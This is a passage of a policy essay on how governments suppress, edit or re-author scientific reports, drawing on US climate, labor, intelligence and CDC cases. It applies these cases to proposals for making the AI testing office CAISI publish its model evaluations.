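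The act mostly failed on the first of the four questions, whether it prevented interference. It did better at exposing one kind of interference, because anyone who knows the deadline can see that a report is missing. Nobody could have detected CAISI's June 2026 halt this way, since no report was due. The act got an overdue assessment produced once, after a lawsuit. Nobody faced consequences under the act. Armstrong declared a violation and kept the case open to enforce her order, but she did not penalize the officials.

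Arguably, the law has also made things worse. The sixth NCA will carry the same official name as the previous five, even if its authors reject most of what those contain, and without the law there might have been no report at all. For climate, I think the duty is still worth having, because thousands of scientists have the data to answer a bad assessment point by point. The argument against a duty is stronger for AI. Few outsiders could rerun CAISI's tests of the leading American models, so a law that forced out a misleading report might do real harm.

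### The bills on CAISI

On 25 June 2026, the House Science Committee voted 29–0 to approve H.R. 9363, a bill that would put CAISI into law, according to the committee's record, *Full Committee Markup*. The vote came about two weeks after the Wall Street Journal reported the halt to CAISI's public reports. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored the bill, with cosponsors from both parties. The bill would rename the office the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

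The text that the committee took up, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), would require the director to evaluate AI systems from both American and adversary developers. The director "may" publish the results "as the Director determines appropriate", so a halt like the one in June would be legal if the director agreed to it. The commerce secretary would appoint the director, who would have no fixed term and no protection against dismissal.

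An earlier version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), would at least have required the center to publish its standards and guidelines. The substitute dropped that duty, although the committee's record describes its changes as "conforming and technical". The substitute also added an integrity clause requiring the director to follow the internal review procedures of NIST's laboratories when publishing. This would be a modest protection, but it applies only as far as "practicable and appropriate".

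The confidentiality clause could matter more than either. The center could not publish information that a developer had shared with it unless the developer agreed, and nobody could obtain that information under FOIA. This protection is fair for trade secrets, but a company could argue that it also covers the scores CAISI obtains by testing a model the company lent it. CAISI faces no such restriction on open-weight Chinese models, so the bill could write into law the present imbalance between reports on Chinese and American models.

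The bill does require one report, which the commerce secretary would have to send to two congressional committees every year. It would cover the center's budget, its goals, the competition with foreign adversaries and any new AI abilities that may affect national security. The secretary, a political appointee, would be responsible for it instead of the center's director, and nobody would have to publish it. This section of the bill would expire after five years.

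Funding is also unsettled. The bill authorizes $20 million a year, twice what Congress gave CAISI for 2026. Obernolte called his own figure "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He also withdrew an amendment to lift a cap of 15 on the experts the center could hire on special pay.

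The rival proposals mostly target AI companies. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a broad discussion draft in June that would also put CAISI into law, with $100 million a year for three years, as FedScoop reported. In July they drew the FRONTIER Act from that draft, as Baeza Garcia (2026) explains in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the act's main requirements for developers, including risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. The auditors would need a license and would report to CAISI, according to Cybersecurity Dive. That would give CAISI a great deal of new information, but would not by itself make the audits public.

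Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released a six-point framework on 7 October. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes a plan in which NIST would set standards, government and outside groups would test models continuously, and developers would disclose risks publicly. The framework has no legislative text, and a committee aide said enforcement would be worked out later. Cantwell had earlier cosponsored a bill by the Republican Todd Young to put the center into law and have it write voluntary testing standards. Ted Cruz, who chairs the committee, has spoken of a role for "independent judges" in AI safety, and the majority leader, John Thune, is working on his own bill.

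| Proposal | Public government reports | Dates | Authors' rights | Right to sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Change Research Act, 1990 | Not required; the report goes to the president and Congress | Every four years | None | None in the text; a court found a way in through the research plan |
| H.R. 9363, June 2026 | Optional | Yearly report to two committees | None | None |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Developers disclose; auditors report to CAISI | None announced for government reports | None announced | None announced |
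| Cantwell framework, October 2026 | Developers disclose | "Continuous" testing, no deadlines | None announced | Enforcement undecided |

Disclosure by developers is useful, but a company's report on its own product cannot replace an official test. None of these proposals directly addresses the case where a government has tested a model and would prefer not to publish the result.

### What an AI mandate would need to contain

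These nine clauses would close the gaps that the climate law left open. Every one of them costs something.

1. The director of the center, or of any body that takes over its work, issues the report. The 1990 act gave its duty to a committee that the Clinton administration later disbanded, and CAISI no longer has the name it opened under. The cost is that the commerce secretary loses a chance to catch mistakes.

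2. The report is due within a fixed time after a model's public release, perhaps 30 days, for any model above a published threshold. A four-year cycle, or even a yearly one, would be useless for AI. CAISI took 31 days over GLM-5.2, so the deadline is realistic for one model. With several releases in a month, the tests would get thinner unless CAISI's budget grew.

3. The duty covers American models as well as foreign ones. This is the most expensive clause, because American developers could respond by ending early access. CAISI could still test the released product as an ordinary customer. But then the model's safeguards would be on, and the results might understate what it can do.

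4. Each report covers a fixed list of topics: the main scores, comparisons with other models, refusal rates, uncertainties, and differences from the developer's own claims. The law should not name particular tests. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what they should, and a test written into a statute would soon be out of date. Leaving the choice open does let an office pick easy tests.

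5. The public gets the report on the same day as Congress, with any secret material in a separate annex. The law would also have to make clear that CAISI's own scores do not count as a company's confidential information. Some companies would share less as a result.

6. The center publishes the names of the authors and how it chose them, and anyone who removes an author gives written reasons. In a small office, naming people exposes them to pressure from companies and politicians, and the clause would make it slower to remove an author who is simply bad at the job.

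7. Congress sets aside money for the reports, and permanent government staff do the core work. This guards against a repeat of April 2025, when the end of one contract left the NCA without its staff. Contractors are easier to hire for rare skills, though, and money that Congress has reserved can't move when priorities change.

8. If a report is late, the commerce secretary tells Congress and the public why within a week. This would cost almost nothing. It would reveal which models CAISI had tested, and an unhelpful secretary could write "under review" every time, but even that would have made the June halt official.

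9. Members of the public have a legal right to the reports and may sue if one does not appear. They would still have to show a real injury, which a bank or hospital that relies on the model might manage. Congress could also let one of its chambers sue, since Armstrong cited a 1998 case in which a court had allowed the House of Representatives to do so over census figures. The cost is more litigation, including from developers who want to delay a bad result. Lawsuits are also slow: the environmental groups waited from 2006 to 2008 for their assessment. A court could make CAISI start publishing again, but its order would come far too late to rescue the report that prompted the suit.

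## Choosing the authors and protecting the head of the office

Even when a law requires a government to publish a report, the choice of who writes it can settle much of the result. Suppose two honest testers each have a week with a new AI model. One tests whether it helps a beginner make a pathogen, and the other measures its coding skill and price. Both could write accurate reports, but an official who preferred the second could get it by hiring its author. Comparing drafts would not reveal this choice, because nobody would have changed the text.

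US law has rules for choosing outside advisers and, in some cases, limits on dismissing the officials who run an office. Both came under heavy strain in 2025 and 2026.

### The Climate Working Group

In spring 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, asked five people to review climate science for his department. John Christy and Roy Spencer are atmospheric scientists at the University of Alabama in Huntsville, Judith Curry is a climatologist who used to teach at Georgia Tech, Steven Koonin is a physicist who served in Obama's Energy Department, and Ross McKitrick is an economist. All five question mainstream climate science or policy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration’s climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026). They called themselves the Climate Working Group.

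Wright wrote in the foreword to the group's report that he "exerted no control over their conclusions". Curry (2025), in *Climate science is baaaack*, quotes him approvingly. That may well be true, but her own account shows why he didn't need to control them. The group chose its topics partly by what its members knew about, and favored issues they thought earlier assessments had neglected, such as the benefits of carbon dioxide for crops and the recent rebound of coral reefs. It made "fairly minor changes" after eight Energy Department scientists and administrators reviewed the draft. The group concluded that warming might do less economic damage than commonly believed, and that aggressive policies against it could do more harm than good.

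The department did set the question. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Court Rules Trump Administration’s Secret “Climate Working Group” Violated Federal Law* (2026) quotes an email of 19 April 2025 in which a political official gave the five their "exact charge", which was to update the science behind the endangerment finding. In that 2009 decision, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found that greenhouse gases threaten public health, and most federal climate policy rested on it. The official added that the EPA wanted the report to carry the Energy Department's brand. That summer the EPA proposed repealing the finding and cited the report 22 times, by the campaign group's count.

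The Los Angeles Times says that Wright picked the group shortly after the White House dismissed the sixth NCA's authors. The emails suggest he picked it earlier, since an Energy Department appointee was already sending its five members extracts from the Clean Air Act on 14 April, two weeks before the dismissals. This doesn't prove that anyone planned the group as a substitute for the dismissed authors. But in May a department employee invited the five to consider contributing to the sixth NCA, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *Plaintiffs’ Brief on Remedies* (2026), and in December the administration asked them to write it.

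### What the advisory-committee law requires

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 applies when the government asks a group that includes outsiders for collective advice. Before such a committee meets, the agency must publish a notice, explain why it can't get the advice some other way, and file a charter. It must look widely for nominees and write a plan for a membership that is "fairly balanced" in its points of view. It must make sure that the official who appoints the members doesn't improperly influence their advice. The committee's meetings and records are open to the public.

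The Energy Department did none of this. The five authors met in secret at least 18 times, and the public first saw their work when the department released it on 29 July 2025. Two weeks later, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued.

The government's only defense on the merits was an exemption for groups that meet to exchange facts or information with a federal official. It also argued that the case was moot because Wright had disbanded the group the day before the government's reply was due. Judge William Young of the federal district court in Massachusetts rejected the exemption defense in September. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*, he reasoned that a single round of feedback on a draft was not an exchange of facts, and that no reasonable jury could call the report a mere review of the literature.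 In December the government stopped contesting the violation, and Young ordered it to hand over the records.

In his four-page judgment of 30 January 2026, he declared that the act applied to the group and that the release of records had repaired the harm to the plaintiffs. He dismissed the EPA from the case for lack of evidence that it had broken this law. The plaintiffs had asked Young to go further by declaring the membership unbalanced, canceling the department's use of the report, removing it from the official website, and barring the department from giving more work to the five members.

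He left the report in place. The department said it was pleased with that part of the decision, and its spokesman, Ben Dietderich, accused the plaintiffs of trying to "silence scientists". In May 2026 the Department of Energy still described the report on its *Climate* page as the work of "five independent scientists".

The department's defense has some merit. The authors signed their names, and Wright invited the public to comment on the report. More than 85 scientists responded with a 459-page rebuttal. Curry also says that those who wrote earlier climate assessments ignored comments from people like her. But the act gave Wright a lawful way to address that complaint. He could have appointed a committee that included some of the five along with scientists who disagreed with them, and let the public watch their debates.

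### What the ruling changed

The EPA repealed the endangerment finding in February 2026, about two weeks after the judgment, but it no longer relied on the report. It cited "concerns raised by some commenters" in a footnote, according to E&E News' *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback*. The agency instead based the repeal on its reading of the Clean Air Act. Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program notes that the EPA's head "continues to harbor concerns" about the 2009 science but did not use them to justify the decision.

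It is hard to say how much of this the lawsuit achieved. The scientists' rebuttal and a critical report from the National Academies gave the EPA good reasons to drop the group's work. Citing a report from a committee that the government had admitted was unlawful would also have made the repeal easier to challenge. The lawsuit probably helped, but the repeal still went ahead.

On the four questions, the act did not prevent the interference, but it was very effective at exposing it, since nobody outside would have read the emails without the lawsuit. There was no earlier report to restore, and the disputed one stayed online. Wright faced no personal consequence beyond the declaration. The disclosure was less useful because Young refused in September to order an early release of the records, so people had to comment on the EPA's proposal without them.

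The act would not cover CAISI's assessments, because CAISI's own employees write them and the act exempts committees made up entirely of full-time or permanent part-time federal employees. An administration that convened five friendly outsiders to write a rival assessment would have to follow the act's rules, but it could avoid them by hiring the same five as permanent staff.

### Dismissing the person in charge

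An official who can't choose the authors may still be able to dismiss the person who leads them. Three recent American cases differ widely in how much anyone can prove about the motive for the dismissal.

The motive is clearest at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which produces the monthly job figures. On 1 August 2025 it reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July, and it cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000. Within hours Trump ordered the dismissal of its commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, and claimed on social media, without evidence, that the figures were "rigged" to make him look bad. Revisions are routine, because some employers report late. Trump's adviser Kevin Hassett said the president wanted his own people at the bureau to make the figures more reliable. Fewer employers do answer the surveys than used to, which is a real problem for reliability, but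 the decline began years before McEntarfer's appointment. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed to the same job in his first term, called the dismissal groundless.

The figures stayed intact after McEntarfer's career deputy took over. The next report, on 5 September, was worse, showing 22,000 new jobs in August and a small loss in June. Hundreds of career staff compile the numbers by published methods, and the commissioner has little part in the calculation. Trump's first choice as successor, E. J. Antoni of the conservative Heritage Foundation, had attacked the bureau's work, and the White House withdrew his nomination at the end of September.

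The evidence about motive is strong but less direct for two removals at the National Intelligence Council, whose senior analysts write the joint judgments of the US spy agencies. In April 2025 the council judged that Venezuela's government was probably not directing the gang Tren de Aragua's activities in the United States. Trump had claimed the opposite to justify deporting people under a 1798 wartime law. A FOIA request made the memo public in early May. About a week later the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, removed the council's acting chair, Mike Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof.

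Gabbard's office said she was ending the "politicization" of intelligence and did not say that the memo was the reason for the dismissals. The New York Times then reported on emails in which Joe Kent, her acting chief of staff, asked analysts to rework the assessment so that critics could not use it against her or the president. If the emails are as reported, Kent's request alone fits the definition of political interference, and it makes the memo a likely but unproven cause of the dismissals. Even so, the analysts' judgment stood, and people could read it because a records law had already forced its release.

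### CAISI's three heads in 2026

Far less is public about why CAISI keeps losing its leaders. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, and within days replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. An Associated Press story carried by ABC News described Burns as "hired and then fired", but *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that he was still going through the hiring paperwork. A department official thanked Burns and said only that the department had decided to go in a different direction.

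Mitchell mentions Burns's past at Anthropic as a possible reason, because the company had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its AI and the defense secretary had declared it a "supply chain risk". The department may also have had a fair objection, since a director who had just left Anthropic would have been judging its models and those of its rivals. The department gave neither reason, so both are guesses.

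Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, reported Fall's departure on 21 July, four days after CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2. No evidence links the two events. The head of NIST has been acting director since Fall left.

The office head's title may matter less than it appears to. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a story from The Information, a technology news site. According to that story, the commerce secretary had invited Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross six months earlier to manage CAISI jointly, and the White House was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to work under them. Senator Budd later wrote to the two men about the June halt. The invitation would date from April, the month when Burns arrived and left. If the story is right, Fall shared control with them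 for his whole time in the job, including during the halt. Rules about dismissal would not have protected him from a superior who took over the work.

### What Trump v. Slaughter leaves

Congress has long tried to protect some officials by allowing their dismissal only for cause. It let presidents remove members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump dismissed the two Democratic members, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without claiming any of these, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes. A district court ruled that Slaughter could resume her duties, but the Supreme Court suspended the order and took the case.

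On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled six to three for Trump and overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed such protections. According to Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency*, Congress may no longer give for-cause protection to the heads of agencies that exercise executive power.

CAISI's supporters would be unwise to rely on the argument that it exercises no executive power because it measures models and can't order anyone to do anything. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that "not all offices created by Congress necessarily come with executive power", but Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) points out that his examples were the federal courts and the Federal Reserve. In a companion case, the Court declined to let Trump fire a Federal Reserve official. CAISI, a small division of the Commerce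 Department, is very different from a central bank.

CAISI's low rank may help it more. The new rule concerns the heads of agencies, and in *United States v. Perkins* (1886) the Court allowed Congress to restrict the dismissal of lower officers appointed by a department's head. Congress could probably still let the commerce secretary dismiss CAISI's director only for cause, though after *Slaughter* a president would have a better chance of getting that clause struck down. He could also dismiss secretaries until he found one who would cooperate, but that would be politically harder than making a private phone call.

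A fixed term is easier to defend in court but protects much less. McEntarfer's statute allowed removal before the end of her four-year term, and Trump dismissed her about a year and a half into it. A term does make an early dismissal conspicuous because its end date is known, whereas Burns had no term to cut short.

Under the Constitution, only the president, the courts or the head of a department may appoint officers of this kind, so a Commerce Department board of outside scientists could only give the secretary a shortlist of candidates for director. If the secretary could dismiss the board's members, the protection it offered would depend on how embarrassing it would be to dismiss them all. A shortlist would still have been useful in April, because it would have forced the department to consider Burns's Anthropic connection before offering him the job.

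Making the director a career civil servant is another option, but that status did not protect Collins and Langan-Riekhof at the intelligence council. Civil service rules make career officials hard to sack but much easier to remove from a particular post. On his first day back in office, Trump also signed an order reviving a category for career staff who influence policy. Staff in that category lose the usual right to appeal a dismissal, and officials could easily claim that a director who issues findings on AI risk influences policy. Career status could also leave a new government stuck for years with a mediocre director.

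Congress could also require written reasons before the head of the office is dismissed. It already requires written reasons and 30 days' notice for dismissing inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies. Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them in January 2025 without giving that notice. A judge later held that he had broken the law but declined to reinstate them.

The labor bureau's experience suggests a simpler measure. When McEntarfer left, a career deputy who knew the work took over, and the reports continued on schedule. At CAISI, the head of NIST, who could already stop a report, filled the vacancy. Congress could require the senior career scientist to act as director whenever the post is empty, with full authority to issue reports. This would not stop a determined president, but he would gain less from a vacancy.

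### The president's council and its report on AI risks

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a body outside CAISI, will produce the report on AI risks that Trump has commissioned. Trump set up the council by executive order in January 2025, and Kratsios and David Sacks chair it. IQ.wiki, an online encyclopedia, dates the announcement of its first members to 25 March 2026. They included Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, Larry Ellison of Oracle, the Google co-founder Sergey Brin, and Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests heavily in AI companies.

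Most of these people would lose money if a report on AI risks led to strict rules. Meta's Llama was one of the products that testers broke in the unpublished Arlington exercise. The White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026) calls the members the nation's "foremost luminaries" and says their task is to strengthen American leadership. That task is reasonable for such a council but an awkward starting point for a report on what could go wrong.

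The members' knowledge is a good reason to include them. Few academics have seen the unreleased systems that Brin or Zuckerberg can see, and a panel without anyone from the industry could easily miss the most important risks. The advisory-committee law doesn't forbid members with a financial interest, but it requires a fair balance of viewpoints for the job the committee has to do. This membership might be balanced enough for a council on American technology in general, but a report on AI risk would also need people who study AI failures for a living and don't work for the companies. Plaintiffs might struggle to enforce the balance requirement, because courts disagree about whether a judge can decide what counts as balanced.

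The rules on openness are easier to enforce. Earlier versions of the council worked under a public charter and held open meetings, so the government would find it hard to claim that this one is exempt. But a subgroup that reports to the full council rather than directly to the government can generally meet in private. If three or four members draft the risk report and the council approves it at a short public session, most of the important discussion could happen in private.

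The council's work has been hard to follow. Foushee, a House Democrat from North Carolina, wrote to ask for more transparency and noted that the administration's own summary of its 2025 achievements in science and technology did not mention the council. By early December 2026 the White House had apparently published neither the risk report nor a deadline for it. Anyone who wants to know who is drafting the report should ask for the charter, the membership plan and the meeting notices now. The Climate Working Group's records came out nearly five months after its report, too late to use in comments on the policy the report supported.

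## Controlling changes between the draft and the final text

Officials who chose a report's authors seldom need to change the draft. When career scientists have written something the government dislikes, the easiest way to change the message is to edit it. Such edits are hard to object to because every report needs some editing, and a softened verb looks like ordinary caution. A pattern becomes visible only when someone compares the draft with the final text, and outsiders rarely have the draft. In two American cases, one under George W. Bush and one under Barack Obama, investigators obtained enough drafts and emails to trace the changes.

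### Philip Cooney and the climate research plan

Philip Cooney, a lawyer, had worked for more than 15 years at the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main trade association, and had led its climate team. In 2001 he joined the White House Council on Environmental Quality as chief of staff. He edited drafts of the July 2003 research plan that the 1990 climate law requires.

According to the House Oversight Committee's *Political Interference with Climate Change Science under the Bush Administration* (2007), Cooney and a colleague, Bryan Hannegan, made at least 294 edits to drafts of the plan in four rounds. The committee counted 181 that emphasized scientific uncertainty and 113 that played down the human role in warming. It found only "dozens" of each kind in the published plan. The table gives three of them.

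| Government scientists' draft | After White House editing |
|---|---|
| Warming "will" affect Arctic land areas | Warming "may" affect Arctic land areas |
| Models "have demonstrated" that recent changes are "consistent with" a significant human contribution | Models "have indicated" that they are "likely consistent with" one |
| Abrupt changes could have "severe" impacts on goods and services | The impacts could be "significant (positive or negative)" |

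A reader who saw only the right-hand column would find nothing plainly false. The scientists' phrase "consistent with" was already cautious, and adding "likely" left it with almost no meaning.

The council also deleted nine references to the National Climate Assessment of 2000. Cooney testified that he thought a legal settlement with the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank, prevented the plan from mentioning the assessment. Another White House official had told him in March 2003 that the lawsuit ended without any agreement.

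The scientists' replies survive for another document, the climate program's annual report to Congress. The New York Times printed one of Cooney's handwritten changes to the October 2002 draft, which replaced "is undergoing" with "may be undergoing" in a statement about rapid change on Earth. On 4 November the program's director, James Mahoney, and his colleague Richard Moss wrote back to Cooney. They had accepted about 80% of the council's roughly 110 revisions and explained what was wrong with some of the others. Cooney had written that better climate models could provide information about ecosystems "in the long run", and they answered that research was already providing it. They also warned that deleting a paragraph on research needs would make the summary less accurate. Cooney wrote "no" beside some of the wordings they suggested instead. The published report kept "in the long run" and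 left out the paragraph.

In *Preliminary Minority Views on Draft Committee Report*, Tom Davis (2007), the committee's senior Republican, accused the majority of exaggerating. Mahoney, a meteorologist with an MIT doctorate, had final authority over the program's reports and had confirmed this in writing. Nearly 30 agencies besides Cooney's council commented on the plan. Cooney testified that the agencies often rejected his edits, and the committee had interviewed nobody who received them. The council's chairman, James Connaughton (2007), also testified that a scientist oversaw the program. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considered the edits trivial and noted that the National Research Council later reviewed the plan and urged the government to carry it out.

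Davis was right that the final decision was Mahoney's, which makes Mahoney partly responsible for the edits that got through. But in July 2003 Cooney asked Mahoney for assurance that the council's comments were in the final draft, since otherwise he would have to reread more than 330 pages. An adviser who couldn't insist on his edits would have had little reason to check. The research council's approval shows that the final plan was sound enough to use, but it is weak evidence about the editing, because reviewers of a finished text can judge only whether each sentence is defensible, and sentences containing "may" nearly always are.

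The edits became public in June 2005, after Rick Piltz, an official in the program, gave drafts to the press. Cooney resigned within days and went to work for ExxonMobil. By then the plan was almost two years old, and the government apparently never reissued it with the scientists' wording.

### The climate section of the EPA's 2003 report

In spring 2003 Cooney also edited the EPA's first national report on the state of the environment. He deleted the statement that climate change has global consequences for health and the environment. He replaced a National Research Council quotation that attributed rising temperatures to human activities with a sentence about "some activities" that may affect the balance of incoming and outgoing radiation. He also added a reference to a paper, funded by the American Petroleum Institute, that disputed whether the twentieth century had been unusually warm.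 In a memo to the vice president's office, he called the paper a "counterbalance" to the National Academy of Sciences and the UN's climate panel.

Cooney's covering note read "These changes must be made." He testified that this was not an order and that he only wanted the EPA to respond to comments it had ignored. An official at the White House budget office was more explicit, telling the agency that "no further changes may be made".

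EPA staff wrote on 29 April that the report's climate section "no longer accurately represents scientific consensus on climate change", according to The Seattle Times' *White House led rewrite of EPA report* (2003). They gave the agency's head, Christine Todd Whitman, three options, and she chose to drop the section. Accepting the White House's edits would be easiest but would expose the EPA to severe criticism from scientists. Dropping the section might be the only way to satisfy both sides. Refusing the edits and negotiating was the only approach that could produce a credible text, but it might antagonize the White House.

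According to Davis, Connaughton testified that this was Whitman's own idea and "a perfect solution". He said the public could turn instead to a document that 1,300 scientists had helped to develop, apparently meaning the research plan, which Cooney was still editing.

By dropping the section, Whitman kept text her staff could not defend out of an EPA report. But an omission is harder to criticize than a disputed edit because there is no altered sentence to point to. Readers learned why the section was missing only because EPA officials spoke to the press and internal documents reached reporters shortly before the report came out in June.

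The same thing had happened more quietly the year before. In August 2002 Cooney asked why the EPA's annual air-quality report mentioned climate. The next day he reported that the agency had agreed to leave it out and would prepare answers in case anyone asked. Readers could have noticed the omission by comparing the new report with the 2000 edition, which had a section on global warming. A legal list of required topics, like the one Congress wrote for the NCA, would have made the omission obvious.

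### The offshore drilling summary

In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. On 27 May the Interior Department published a report with 22 recommendations for safer drilling. Seven experts identified by the National Academy of Engineering had reviewed these recommendations. The executive summary also contained a recommendation by the interior secretary, Ken Salazar, to stop drilling on 33 wells for six months, which the experts had not reviewed.

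The Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *Federal Moratorium on Deepwater Drilling* (2010) reconstructs the night before publication. At 11:38 p.m. Salazar's counselor, Steve Black, emailed the White House a draft summary with the moratorium on the first page and the statement about the experts' review on the second, directly after the list of safety recommendations. At 2:13 a.m. an aide to Carol Browner, the president's energy adviser, sent back two edited versions. Both had the statement directly after the moratorium, where a reader would naturally take its phrase "the recommendations contained in this report" to include the moratorium.

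Black read the final version and saw no problem. The report and the draft summary had gone through the department's sign-off, but the final summary had not. Every Interior official the investigators interviewed denied any intention to mislead.

The edit changed no finding, so checking the summary's facts against the report would not have caught it. The experts noticed because their names were attached to it. Several of them signed a letter to Louisiana's governor and two senators, explaining that they had not reviewed or agreed to the moratorium. On 3 June the department apologized in writing, and Salazar later apologized by telephone and in person.

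In *Report of Investigation*, the acting inspector general, Mary Kendall (2010), concluded that the White House's reordering had created the false impression. She found that the department had not "definitively violated" the Information Quality Act, which covers the accuracy of what federal agencies publish, and that its apology appeared to have fixed the problem. Three of the experts told her investigators that they accepted it was a mistake, though one added that he didn't know. A federal judge struck down the first moratorium, as Dina Cappiello (2010) noted in *White House altered drilling safety report* for the Associated Press, and the department later issued another.

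The evidence about intent is weak. The investigators could not get all the documents that might have mattered or interview the White House staff who edited the summary, according to the House Natural Resources Committee (2012), which Republicans then controlled. Kendall (2012) confirmed that the department had refused to give Congress some of the documents, citing executive branch confidentiality. She had not looked into the matter further because nobody had sent her new evidence. The edit may have come from an exhausted aide trying to improve the summary's flow, or from one who saw that the moratorium would look better with seven engineers behind it. Both explanations are believable and fit the timestamps.

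### The CDC's weekly report in 2020

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes many of its urgent findings in the *Morbidity and Mortality Weekly Report*. Before the pandemic, officials outside the agency did not see drafts or take part in editing. The CDC's second-in-command, Anne Schuchat, called this arrangement a firewall.

The firewall broke down in May 2020, according to the House's Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, then under Democratic control. Schuchat had written an article on the government's response to the virus in January and February. The article did not conclude that the administration had done everything possible, and Health Secretary Alex Azar was unhappy with it. Two former CDC officials said he threatened to take over approval of the weekly report. The CDC then added political appointees, including the department's press chief, Michael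 Caputo, and his adviser Paul Alexander, to the list of people who received summaries of forthcoming articles.

Access to summaries alone led to months of pressure. On 8 August Alexander demanded that all issues stop unless he could read and "tweak" each one. Christine Casey, an editor, testified that a superior, Michael Iademarco, told her to delete Alexander's email, and that she printed a copy first. Iademarco didn't recall telling her to delete it, and the CDC's director, Robert Redfield, denied giving any such instruction.

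In December 2020 the subcommittee's chairman, James Clyburn (2020), counted at least 13 reports that appointees had tried to alter or block. The final count, in October 2022, was at least 19 (18 articles in the weekly report and one health alert). Appointees succeeded in altering or delaying at least five. Many of the effects were small. An October article about an outbreak started by a 13-year-old got a different title, and the health alert, on a dangerous syndrome in children, went out a day late. The longest delay was for an article on prescriptions of hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that Trump had promoted against the virus. The CDC had scheduled the article for 30 June but published it on 4 September.

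Republicans drew the opposite conclusion from some of the same testimony. The House Oversight Committee's *Select Subcommittee Witness Confirms No Politicization of CDC Scientific Publications* (2020) quotes Charlotte Kent, the weekly report's editor-in-chief, who testified that outside forces had not delayed any report and that a suggested edit had not changed the science. CDC officials also told the Democrats that the journal had kept its scientific integrity.

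The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Redfield had asked to delay an article about an outbreak at a Georgia summer camp by two days and had sent two edits to its text. He was a political appointee, but he worked inside the CDC. Kent could therefore truthfully answer that no outsider had caused a delay, and a firewall around the whole agency would not have blocked his requests.

Publicity got Alexander off the list faster than any rule did. On 9 September 2020 a Politico reporter asked the department about him, and two days later the CDC's acting chief of staff had him removed from the list. Alexander left the department that month.

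### The weekly report since January 2025

Under the second Trump administration, the main question has been whether articles appear at all. In January 2025 the administration froze communications at the health agencies, and the weekly report missed issues for the first time in more than 60 years. That October the administration sent layoff notices to the report's staff, then withdrew them within days.

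In the clearest dispute, the CDC's acting director, Jay Bhattacharya, held back an article by the agency's own scientists because of concerns about its method. The article found that the latest COVID vaccine roughly halved adults' risk of hospital and emergency visits over the winter. It had passed the agency's scientific review and was due out on 19 March 2026, according to *CDC blocks publication of report showing COVID vaccine efficacy* from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease center at the University of Minnesota.

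A test-negative design looks at people who seek care for respiratory symptoms and compares those who test positive for COVID with those who test negative. If the odds of being vaccinated are 45% as high among the positives as among the negatives, researchers estimate that the vaccine is 55% effective. The estimate can be off if, for example, vaccinated people seek care more readily or have a different history of infection than unvaccinated people.

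The objection concerned the evidence, which is normally a legitimate reason to send a draft back. Bhattacharya, who also directs the National Institutes of Health, defended his decision in an opinion piece (Washington Examiner, *CDC head Jay Bhattacharya hits back at critics*, 2026). But he intervened after the scientific review had finished, and the weekly report had recently carried a study of flu vaccines that used the same method. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that major medical journals had also published COVID vaccine studies based on it. A reviewer who thinks a method is unsound should apply that view to every study that uses it, or explain why one study is different.

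Inside Medicine, a newsletter for doctors, obtained the blocked manuscript and posted it. The study appeared in *JAMA Network Open* on 23 June with the same method, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *CDC's chief blocked a COVID vaccine study* (2026). The leaked version put the vaccine's effectiveness against hospitalization at 53–55% for adults with normal immune systems. The published result was 55%, according to CIDRAP's *Study suggests 2025-26 COVID vaccine cuts emergency, urgent care visits by half*. The journal's peer reviewers evidently did not consider the method disqualifying. Anyone could compare the two versions and see that the main finding remained, though it came out 96 days late and without the CDC's name on the cover.

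By November 2026, other CDC scientists were also turning to outside journals to publish urgent information, according to the Associated Press' *Takeaways from AP interview with CDC Director Erica Schwartz* (2026). Outside publication protects findings that a journal wants and can publish in time. CAISI's testers could hardly publish a test this way if a company had lent them the model under an agreement.

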